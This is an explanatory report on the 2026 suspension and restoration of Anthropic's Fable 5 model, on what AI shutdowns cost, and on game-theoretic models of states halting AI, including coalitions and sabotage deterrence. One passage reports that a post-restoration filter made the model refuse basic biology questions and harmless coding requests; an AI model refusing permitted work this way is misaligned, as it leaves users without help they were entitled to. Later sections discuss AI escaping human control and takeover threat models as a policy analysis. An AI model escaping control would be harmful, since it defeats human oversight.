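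On June 26 the government let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reported that the Commerce Department kept the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

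Some of the harm to users continued after the shutdown ended, because the model came back slightly more restricted. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints that the model now refused basic biology questions.

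### What users fell back on

Losing Fable 5 was fairly easy to cope with because Anthropic's other models stayed available, and Opus 4.8 was the obvious replacement. Customers who wanted a model that no government could withdraw could also choose the downloadable coding models that Cohere, a Canadian company, and Moonshot AI released that week. Many coding tools can work with any of these models, so switching meant changing one setting, according to The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026).

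Switching is harder for a company that doesn't know where it uses a model. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to search their sales platforms, coding tools and automated workflows for hidden links to Fable 5. Many companies may be unprepared for a wider stop. ITPro reported that in a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, 79% worked at organizations with no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Those organizations have probably never practiced working without the agent either. Smaller companies may be more exposed because they can less easily afford to spread their work over several models.

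### Whether the order helped Chinese developers

Critics complained that the order would drive customers to Chinese models. Politis reported that Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, called banning Fable while selling China advanced chips "a gift to China".

Some evidence supports this. The Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai) opened its GLM-5.2 model to subscribers the day after the order and advertised that nobody could take it away. Zhipu's shares rose by more than 30% the following Monday (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). But investors were also reacting to a strong new model, so the order can't explain the whole rise.

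Chinese models were also already popular. Gordon notes that they had overtaken American ones on OpenRouter, a service that offers access to many models. Price is a large part of the reason. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of output, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5. The order probably helped Chinese developers, but it came too late to explain their models' popularity.

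### What happened to programmers' work

The best measurement of the suspension's effect comes from *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), by Yining Hua, a researcher at Harvard. On GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, programmers propose changes as "pull requests", which somebody then merges into the project or rejects. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can add a label naming the model that helped. Hua used these labels to follow 297 developers who had tried Fable 5 before the suspension.

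Hua compared the Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but not Fable 5. Anything that affected all programmers on the same day, such as a holiday, should show up in both groups' results. If the Fable users' results got worse during the suspension and the other group's didn't, the loss of Fable would be the likely cause.

The main measure was the share of pull requests merged within seven days. That share was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. The data are therefore consistent with no effect or a small benefit from Fable.

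Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-written summary, reported that losing Fable barely changed how much work got merged. The figures it gives are correct, but they measure the share of proposed changes that developers merged, not the amount of work. Hua did not estimate the effect of the suspension on the number of merged changes, because there was no reliable control group for it. The paper does give counts of all the pull requests that the Fable users opened, which are useful but need some care:

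| Period in 2026 | Claude-labeled requests naming Fable 5 | Requests per developer per day | Merged within seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release (May 26 to June 9) | None | 4.8 | 92.7% |
| Fable 5 available (June 9 to 12) | 82% | About 10 | 94.6% |
| Suspended (June 15 to 30) | 1% | 5.0 | 91.8% |
| Restored (July 2 to 15) | 27% | 5.2 | 90.5% |

The figure of about ten requests a day comes from dividing the paper's count of 9,202 by the number of developers and the roughly three days Fable was available. These developers' output halved after the suspension, but Hua had chosen people who opened a request with Fable in those three days, so the group was bound to look busy then. Some were probably also trying out a new tool. The burst of activity didn't return when Fable did, which suggests that Fable's absence hadn't ended it.

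The study has other limits. Developers were already merging more than 90% of requests, which left little room for a better model to raise the share. In a sample of 2,019 requests, 95% of merges were by the developer who wrote the change, so a merge mostly shows that this developer was satisfied. Only about 7% of the Fable users' requests during the suspension carried a Claude label, and nobody can tell which AI tool, if any, developers used for the rest.

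Hua suspects that programmers mostly give AI tasks that the older model could already do. If so, a better model would matter most for unusually hard work. The payments company Stripe, for example, reportedly used Fable 5 to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, a job its engineers had expected to take more than two months. Losing the model midway through such a project could have set a company back considerably, and that harm wouldn't appear in the merge rate of ordinary requests.

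### Why losing every model would be different

The suspension is weak evidence of how losing all AI services would affect users. Fable 5's users had had access to it for only three days, so few could have reorganized their work around it or forgotten how to manage without it. They also had a good substitute in Opus 4.8, which accounted for 75% of their labeled requests during the suspension. A shutdown of all AI services would remove Opus 4.8 too.

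Italy came a little closer to that in 2023. On April 1 its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and it lifted the block late that month. Two teams used GitHub records to study how the block affected Italian programmers and got different results.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared programmers in Italy with programmers in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before Italy blocked ChatGPT and the four after. Experienced Italian programmers' overall output didn't change. Less experienced ones became about 10% more likely to record some work on each of the first two working days of the block, perhaps because they no longer lost time correcting ChatGPT's mistakes.

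*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, including the whole of Italy's block on ChatGPT. It found that losing ChatGPT cut Italians' productivity by 6.4%, measured by the projects, saved changes and pull requests they created. They also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages.

The difference in time may explain much of the disagreement. Software work takes weeks to go from design to testing, so the effects of losing AI's help may not show up in the first few days. If so, a short trial shutdown could make AI look easier to do without than it is.

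During Italy's block of ChatGPT, programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, another AI coding tool, or reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which hides the user's location. The ChatGPT of 2023 was also far less capable than today's coding agents. Losing all AI today would therefore probably cut programmers' output by more than 6.4%.

Microsoft researchers found that programmers who adopted coding agents in early 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, according to Pipeline Mag. As a rough estimate, losing the agents would cut merged pull requests by about 19% if that gain simply reversed.

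The loss to employers might be smaller. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 300 million work events at 718 firms up to March 2026. After firms adopted coding agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. But the number of finished tasks and projects didn't rise significantly, and the data rule out a gain of more than 12%. Code review had become a bottleneck, because people took longer to check the extra code and sent more of it back.

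Chen and Stratton also found no sign that coding agents had reduced total employment at these firms, and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. Their estimate for engineers is less precise and is consistent with a fall of up to 13.8%. So most of the people who would have to take over from the agents are probably still there. That could change if the dependence argument is right and companies let these workers' skills decay.

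Software development is also one of the easier fields to run without AI, since a late feature rarely hurts anyone. The evidence is much less useful for judging how a shutdown would affect a hospital that uses AI to sort urgent scans or a bank that uses it to stop fraud.

### What sudden outages have cost

Failures of other widely shared computer systems show how much companies can lose when such a system stops working without warning. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, not counting Microsoft, had a combined $5.4 billion in direct losses.

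CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but that didn't repair the computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to restart many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its loss at $500 million, while most other airlines recovered sooner. The disruption from a shutdown of AI services could also outlast the shutdown itself, because companies would have to check what their agents had left half finished before turning them back on.

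An outage at Amazon Web Services on October 20, 2025, seems to have cost less. It disrupted thousands of companies for much of a day, and the analytics firm CyberCube estimated insured losses at $38 million to $581 million. Total losses were probably higher, because many policies pay out only after an outage lasts several hours.

The CrowdStrike failure is a poor guide to what a month-long AI shutdown would cost. If each day cost as much as that failure, the total would be about $160 billion. This could be too high, because the failure stopped computers that airlines and hospitals needed for basic operations, whereas much of what people do with AI can wait or be done more slowly. But it could also be too low, because companies could expect their computers back within days, so few had to lay off staff or cancel contracts.

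### Who pays for each kind of shutdown

The costs would fall on different people depending on what stopped:

| What stops | Who loses most | What limits the loss | What could make it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | Its developer; users with tasks only it can do | Other models, often from the same company | Automated systems that nobody knew were using it |
| One company's models | The company, its lenders and the firms that rent it chips; customers tied to its tools | Competitors' models | Competitors without enough spare chips |
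| Frontier training | Investors, chipmakers and data center builders; governments with national AI plans | Existing services stay on | Large debts for chips that no longer earn enough |
| All AI services | Everyone who uses AI, especially for urgent work | Staff, older software and manual procedures | Staff who have left; a slow restart |

Losing a single model can cost its developer little. After the June order, the forecasting firm FutureSearch kept its central forecast for Anthropic's revenue in May 2027 at $93 billion a year, but its bad scenarios got worse (*How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast*, 2026). Before the order, it saw a 10% chance that Anthropic would be worth less than $750 billion 90 days after going public. After the order, it saw a 10% chance of a value below $627 billion. Most of that drop reversed when the controls ended. Anthropic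 still warned investors that similar orders could follow, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

Stopping a whole company would be harder on its customers. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Defense Department had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers, so up to a third may still have depended on Anthropic about four months after the order, even though the department was eager to leave. Switching models in a coding tool takes minutes, but an organization with secure networks and its own approval rules needs much longer.

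Competitors would also need enough chips to serve Anthropic's customers. When Fable 5 went offline, Anthropic could use its own chips to run more copies of Opus 4.8. If all of Anthropic's models stopped, its users would turn to OpenAI, Google and others. Those companies might have to limit use or raise prices until they could rent Anthropic's idle chips.

Anthropic would lose sales while still having bills to pay. By May, its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*, so a month without sales would cost it around $4 billion. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investment commentary, lists some of its reported commitments: $1.25 billion a month for computing from xAI, more than $100 billion to Amazon Web Services, and a chip lease of about $36 billion that banks were selling on to other lenders. A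 long shutdown could therefore hurt lenders that had never dealt with Anthropic directly.

Halting only frontier training wouldn't hurt today's users. It might even help them at first, because companies could use the idle training chips to serve existing models more cheaply. Hua also studied programmers who moved to newer Claude models in 2026. Across five upgrades and 1,208 developers, the share of requests merged within a week fell by 0.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Missing one upgrade would probably do most programmers little harm. Missing several years of upgrades could do much more harm, and so could delaying models that would have helped find new medicines.

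Investors would lose money sooner, because they have paid for growth that depends on better models. A company might still earn enough from its existing models to pay its staff, but not enough to repay what it borrowed to buy many more chips. Governments would also have to change their plans. South Korea, for example, has a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models, partly to rely less on foreign ones. If training stopped everywhere tomorrow, countries that are behind would stay behind and would have good reason to object.

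### A rough estimate for one month

The cost of stopping all AI services worldwide for a month can be written as:

**Cost = (yearly value of AI use × share without a fallback ÷ 12) + restart losses + lasting financial losses**

Nobody has measured these quantities well, so the figures are assumptions. Suppose AI companies together earn $250 billion a year, a little over five times the annual rate at which Anthropic was earning in May, and the value users get is four times what they pay. AI use is then worth $1 trillion a year. Suppose also that users have no fallback for 40% of this value, that restarting costs $20 billion, and that lasting financial losses come to $100 billion, about the size of Anthropic's commitment to Amazon.

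A month of lost use would then cost about $33 billion, and the total would be about $153 billion. Changing one assumption at a time gives these totals:

| Assumption | Low value | Total cost | High value | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly value of AI use | $300 billion | $130 billion | $5 trillion | $287 billion |
| Share without a fallback | 10% | $128 billion | 80% | $187 billion |
| Restart losses | $5 billion | $138 billion | $60 billion | $193 billion |
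| Lasting financial losses | $20 billion | $73 billion | $1 trillion | $1,053 billion |

Financial losses matter most for a halt this short, but they are also the easiest to exaggerate. If AI companies' shares fall because investors expect a month without sales, most of that loss is already in the estimate as lost use. The financial figure should include only further damage, such as sound companies going bankrupt, builders abandoning half-finished data centers, or banks refusing loans to businesses unrelated to AI.

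How long people expect the halt to last could matter more than its actual length. A solvent company can borrow to get through a month-long halt if its lenders believe it will end on time. If they think it could last for years, they may refuse on the first day. Governments could lower the cost by announcing in advance how long a halt would last and what would end it, and by lending to companies during it, as Congress did for the airlines in 2001. But if an AI system were out of control, officials might not know when it would be safe to end the halt.

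In a longer halt, the value of AI use and the share of that use without a fallback matter more. Under the original assumptions, a year of lost use would cost $400 billion. If AI use were worth $5 trillion a year and 80% of it had no fallback, the loss would be $4 trillion. In practice the losses wouldn't grow so evenly, because people would find other ways of working, while some companies that could survive one month would fail by the sixth month.

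The value of AI use also depends on whether people have kept the alternatives. Suppose AI saves a bank $10 million a year compared with paying human fraud investigators. While the investigators still work there, losing AI for a year costs the bank $10 million. If the bank has dismissed them all, it could lose far more than AI ever saved it. The $5 trillion figure is meant to allow for such losses. Because of them, surveys of how much time AI saves could badly underestimate the cost of losing it.

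In the earlier example, a $2 trillion halt was worth its cost only if the chance of a $100 trillion disaster was above 2%. For a $153 billion halt, that threshold falls to about 0.15%. Even with $1 trillion in financial losses, it is only about 1%. These thresholds assume that a month's halt would prevent the disaster. They also leave out deaths and injuries, both those from the disaster and those from the halt, such as patients harmed because a hospital lost its AI.

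The estimate also assumes that every country stops. If only one did, its companies would lose customers to foreign competitors that still had AI, and some of those customers would not come back.

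## When rivals gain by refusing to shut down

A country that halted its AI alone could lose customers and also fall behind in AI, because its rival could go on training better models. Whether that risk keeps every government from stopping depends on how dangerous they think AI is and how much each would gain by carrying on alone.

### A model with two states

This illustrative model uses invented figures. Two states each decide whether to halt or continue frontier training without knowing what the other will choose.

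- Halting costs a state 4.
- A state that runs while the other halts gains 10, and the state that halted alone loses a further 10.
- A catastrophe costs each state 100, whoever caused it.
- The chance of a catastrophe is *p* if both run, *q* if only one runs, and zero if neither does.

If the other state halts, a state gets −4 by halting too and 10 − 100*q* by running, so halting is better if 100*q* is more than 14. If the other state runs, a state gets −14 − 100*q* by halting and −100*p* by running, so halting is better if 100(*p* − *q*) is more than 14. In both cases, a state halts only if doing so reduces the danger by enough to make up for the 14 it gives up.

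| | Low danger (*p* = 0.08, *q* = 0.05) | Medium danger (*p* = 0.25, *q* = 0.20) | High danger (*p* = 0.40, *q* = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halt | −4 each | −4 each | −4 each |
| Both run | −8 each | −25 each | −40 each |
| A state that runs alone | +5 | −10 | −10 |
| A state that halts alone | −19 | −34 | −34 |
| Best reply to a halt | Run | Halt | Halt |
| Best reply to a rival who runs | Run | Run | Halt |
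| Outcome | Both run | Both halt or both run | Both halt |

When the danger is low, both states keep running their AI and each gets −8, although each would have gotten −4 if both had halted. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to halt doesn't help, because each state does better by breaking its promise whatever the other does.

When the danger is medium, each state prefers to halt if the other halts and to run if the other runs, so the two are in an assurance game. A state will halt if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to halt. If it thinks the chance is 50%, it will run, even though it would much prefer that both halt.

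With the high danger, each state halts whatever its rival does, and they don't need an agreement.

Other values of *p* and *q* can produce a game of chicken. If *p* is 0.30 and *q* is 0.10, each state would like to run while the other halts, but would halt if it knew the other would run. Both may keep running while each waits for the other to halt. If *p* is below 0.04, both states prefer racing to a joint halt, so there is no dilemma.

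### How dependence and rivalry change the outcome

The more a state depends on AI, the more it would lose by halting, and the less willing it is to halt whatever its rival does. With the medium danger, a state that would lose 4 by halting needs to be 60% sure that its rival will halt, but a state that would lose 9 needs to be 93% sure. Once the loss passes 10, the state will keep running AI even if it is certain that its rival will halt, so the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The same thing happens with the high danger. Governments that could agree to halt frontier training might therefore still refuse to stop all AI services, because they would lose much more.

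Rivalry can raise the gain from running alone, the loss from halting alone, or both. If the gain rises from 10 to 17, the medium-danger case becomes a prisoner's dilemma, because each state is now tempted to run even if its rival halts. If instead the loss rises from 10 to 20, a state needs to be 76% sure its rival will halt, up from 60%, but it still has no reason to run if the rival does halt. Proof that its rival has stopped may therefore be enough for a government that fears domination, while one that wants to dominate must also face a penalty.

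*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model. If losing control of AI would be nine times as bad as winning the race would be good, the race becomes an assurance game once the chance of losing control passes 10%. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. The post's author, who teaches philosophy, concludes that people are wrong to keep calling the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) had also called the race a "trust dilemma", assuming that states care most about survival.

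That is probably right for a government that thinks extinction is a serious possibility, but governments may disagree about how serious the danger is.

### When the sides disagree about the danger

Suppose one government thinks the danger is high and its rival thinks it is low. The rival keeps its AI running. The worried government shuts its own down, even though it expects to fall behind and still face a 20% chance of catastrophe, because it thinks that running its AI too would double that risk.

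If the worried government believed the danger was only medium, it would also keep its AI running, because it would expect its rival to do so. One skeptical government can therefore keep both from shutting down.

Two governments that both fear AI can still fail to shut it down. Suppose both believe in the medium danger, but each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other doesn't and will keep its AI running. Each needs to be 60% confident that the other will shut down before doing so itself, so both keep running. This is why Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) put so much weight on common knowledge of the risk in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report that models a choice between developing AI at a normal pace and accelerating at the expense of safety. Washington and Beijing each have to be afraid and know that the other is too.

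A worried government could also pay its rival to stop. In the example with one worried and one unworried government, the unworried one gives up 9 by halting, while the worried one expects to gain 30 if its rival does. Any payment between 9 and 30 would leave both better off by their own estimates. But such payments would give every government a reason to seem less worried than it is.

### Skimping on safety to win

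In the two-state model, *p* and *q* are fixed, but in a real race the danger depends partly on how careful the racers are, and racing can make them less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this effect.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

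Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but the extra danger matters to it only if it would have won anyway. With more teams, each is less likely to have won anyway, so it has less reason to be careful.

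The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when *µ* is 2, meaning the range of capability is twice the largest advantage a team can get by dropping all its precautions.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
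| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Disaster becomes more likely when there is more enmity between teams and, in most cases, when there are more teams. More surprisingly, it also becomes more likely when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes risks to stay ahead. One exception is that adding teams makes the race safer when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

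Every team in the model is racing and can choose only how carefully, so the model doesn't cover shutdowns. It also assumes that a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) changed both assumptions in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*. In their model, two states can each race or pause, and the winner of a race has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. Losing control can be many times worse than winning is good.

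For evenly matched states in a race where the winner takes everything, their formulas give roughly these results when the states are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people:

- If losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game.
- Above 8.9 times, both pause whatever the other does.

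More uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. A large gap between the states can cause a different problem, in which the leader pauses and the other state races to overtake it.

Two members of the team work with the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence, and the team chose its 15% figure from surveys that vary widely. Their result that a pause can be in a country's own interest is still sound, because it requires only that losing control be considerably worse than losing the race. They leave cases where countries disagree about the danger for later work.

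*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic. In its model, waiting doesn't change the chance of catastrophe, so a state is no more willing to wait when the catastrophe would be worse. Nuclear deterrence is different because an enemy that survives a first strike can retaliate, and a state fears retaliation more when it would do more damage.

In the two-state model, this assumption means setting *p* equal to *q*. If one state runs, the other then always does best to run too, however terrible the catastrophe. But a state could still prefer to halt if its rival halted, so an agreement is possible even under this assumption. The assumption is also probably too strong while the rivals are close together, because a state that drops out gives the other more time to be careful.

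### Experiments with a hidden danger point

People don't always do what game theory predicts. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested whether groups would cooperate to avoid a catastrophe, both when they knew exactly what would trigger it and when they didn't.

Four hundred students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany took part in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap poker chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. A student's fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. Before choosing, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

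In some groups the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20. In others the danger point was uncertain, and a computerized wheel set it between 100 and 200 chips after everyone had contributed. Some groups faced both uncertainties.

| What was uncertain | Average contribution per group | Result in ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151 chips | 8 avoided catastrophe |
| Size of the loss | 156 chips | All 10 avoided it |
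| Danger point | 77 chips | None avoided it |
| Both | 80 chips | None avoided it |

Uncertainty about the catastrophe's severity had no significant effect on cooperation, but uncertainty about the danger point ruined it. In 16 of the 20 groups that didn't know the danger point, the students contributed so little that catastrophe was certain. The other four groups still faced at least an 80% chance of catastrophe, and all four lost when the wheel was spun. Students who didn't know the danger point pledged about 16 chips each, slightly more than those who knew it, but most gave less than they pledged.

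This happens because one more chip can be worth much more when the group knows how many it needs. If everyone knows that the group needs 150 chips to avoid catastrophe and it has 149, the last chip saves its buyer €15. If the number needed could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer. The chip's ordinary benefit brings the total to €0.20, but an expensive chip costs €1.

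Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated that cooperation should fail once the range of possible danger points is wider than 15.8 of the game's chips. They reported on 500 students, though two of the five versions had the same results as in 2012 and were apparently the same games. When the danger point was between 145 and 155, four of the ten groups avoided catastrophe for certain and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. When it was between 140 and 160, every group failed.

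Governments know far less about AI than these students knew about their game. Nobody knows how capable a model has to be before people lose control of it, and there are no agreed odds on where that point lies. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that cooperation suffered most when players knew neither the threshold nor the odds of where it lay, though groups did better if members signaled early that they were willing to contribute.

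But there are good reasons not to apply these results directly to governments. Barrett and Dannenberg's formula predicts that people can cooperate under more uncertainty when the loss is larger. If the loss had been €95 instead of €15, cooperation should have been possible even if the danger point could be anywhere between 100 and 200. Neither experiment tested a loss that large, and the students had only money at stake. Governments also have inspectors, sanctions and years to negotiate, while the students chose once and couldn't punish anyone.

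Coordinating on AI may be harder in another way, because one developer that kept going might cause a disaster by itself, whereas ten students could make up for one who gave nothing.

Governments could try to replace the unknown danger point with an agreed limit, such as a cap on the computation used in training. Everyone would know where the limit was, but they would also know that going slightly over it would probably do no harm, so it would deter cheating only if somebody punished violators. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend that kind of solution for the climate, citing the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

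### Checking that the other side has stopped

Verification is the natural solution to an assurance game. In the two-state model with medium danger, inspections that raised each side's confidence that the other would halt from 50% to 70% would be enough to make both halt instead of race, even without penalties.

Inspection can also help in a prisoner's dilemma, if a state can respond before its rival wins. In the low-danger case, suppose that when inspectors catch a state cheating, the other resumes training at once and both end up with −8. A state that cheats undetected gets +5, and one that keeps the agreement gets −4. Cheating then becomes worse than complying once inspectors would catch it about 70% of the time.

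Abraham and colleagues found a limit to this kind of punishment. If two states make the same choice every year, each can discourage the other from cheating by threatening to accelerate in later years. But in their model, whoever builds AI that can do most human work ends the race, leaving no later years in which to punish them. Cooperation is easier while the end of the race looks far off, because the ordinary benefits of steady progress then matter more than winning. This is a strong argument for agreeing early.

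The best objection is that one side could cheat and win before the other could react. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that "breakout" would be too easy for arms control to be stable, because even a few months' lead might be decisive. Another critic, Hunter Ash, pointed out that building a superintelligence may be the same act as "firing" it, unlike building a nuclear weapon. A country whose rival secretly succeeded would have nothing to retaliate with.

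The danger from cheating depends on how many chips a secret project would need. Inspectors would have a fair chance of finding one that needed hundreds of thousands, but one that used a better algorithm and a modest number of chips could be almost impossible to detect.

Armstrong and colleagues' result about information also suggests that inspectors should be careful about what they reveal. Proof that a rival's chips are idle makes a halt easier to keep, but a detailed report on how far the rival's AI work had progressed before it stopped could make the other side more eager to race if the halt broke down.

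### A coalition without every country

Even if the main rivals stopped, some other country might not. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence because it expects human extinction otherwise. It argues that a halt could work even if some countries didn't join, as long as those that did controlled the advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

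Coalition members would stop supplying chips and chipmaking machines to countries outside the coalition. They would gather their own chips in monitored sites, partly so that outsiders couldn't rent them over the internet. They would forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or work on banned research anywhere in the world. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computers for safe uses, and poorer ones would get help with the costs. Countries that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services, then sanctions, and in an extreme case cyberattacks or the seizure of their hardware.

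In the two-state model, measures like these reduce the gain from running alone. With the low danger, a state that runs alone gets +5 and one that joins the halt gets −4. A penalty of 10 would reduce the +5 to −5, so halting would become the better reply and the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game. Any penalty larger than 9, the gain from running alone, would be enough, even if running remained possible.

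MIRI acknowledges that a few researchers who moved abroad could greatly help an outside project. It also acknowledges that better algorithms could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, though it expects this would take many years for a country with few chips. Watching outsiders would also be expensive, especially at the start, when there would be more of them to watch and fewer members to share the work.

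The most serious objection is that MIRI expects the two main rivals, the United States and China, to be among the coalition's founders. With both as members, the coalition would control nearly everything a frontier developer needs, and the plan looks fairly strong against a smaller country. The plan explains how the two could stop everyone else once they had agreed to stop themselves, but it offers much less if one of them refuses.

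MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea as an example of how the world deals with a country that seeks dangerous technology, but North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. The world has lived with that for two decades. But if MIRI is right that a single uncontrolled superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, a coalition would have to prevent every attempt to build one.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

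If a rival refuses to join a shutdown, a state could threaten to wreck the rival's AI projects, as Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Schmidt, the former Google chief, wanted someone to be ready to unplug AI, and under this proposal a foreign government could fill that role.

They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that great powers would sabotage a rival's attempt to build an AI that could dominate them or escape control, starting with covert interference in training and going as far as physical attacks on data centers. If every government expected this, none would try to build such an AI alone. Hendrycks and his colleagues suggest that one trigger for sabotage should be an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs designs its successors without human help.

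The plan relies on leverage over a rival's infrastructure. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier data centers are large, hot and difficult to bury, which makes them hard to protect from an attack.

Sabotage may not deter a state, because losing a project to an attack may be no worse than giving it up. Suppose a state facing the low danger runs alone and an attack forces it to stop. It ends up with −4, the same as if it had halted voluntarily, so it might as well try. If attacks succeed half the time, they deter the state only if they do it more than 9 in harm beyond the loss of the project. That means destroying expensive equipment or attacking something besides AI, which makes war more likely.

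MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage would probably only delay a determined country, because developers can return to a saved copy of a model and continue training. Even Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. The essay also argues that an intelligence recursion, in which AI does AI research without people, is a poor trigger for sabotage. AI takes over research gradually, and a foreign spy can't easily tell when people are no longer involved. The essay suggests acting much earlier, when a country builds chip factories or gathers many chips in one place, since outsiders can see both.

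The most serious objection seems to be the danger of a mistake. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a government would have no obvious threshold for deciding when to attack, and that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites on the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Each would grow more suspicious of the other, in what he and two RAND colleagues called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the plan assumes.

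Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race. A government that feared a rival's superintelligence might attack even without a theory of deterrence, and agreed steps of escalation would at least give both sides a chance to back down. They add that a trigger doesn't have to be precise. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has tested them. They also hope that the threat of sabotage would push states to accept inspections, which could gradually replace that threat.

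That is a reasonable answer to people who think the alternative is a calm race, but it is less convincing about mistakes. Progress toward superintelligence inside a foreign company is less obvious than a cyberattack that shuts down the power grid. A government that had promised to act on evidence of that progress would be under pressure to attack when it was unsure.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that sabotage would slow AI but not stop it permanently. If developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only threat left would be missile strikes, a situation Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable.

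Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other closely and stay roughly equal in AI. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, so no single moment gives one side total power. If he is right, neither side has much reason to strike first. He also wants countries to protect their AI by hiding it, spreading it out and adding spare capacity. That would make a foreign attack less tempting, but it could also make it harder for a country's own officials to find and stop a system that had escaped their control.

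## What happened when companies and states tried to hold back

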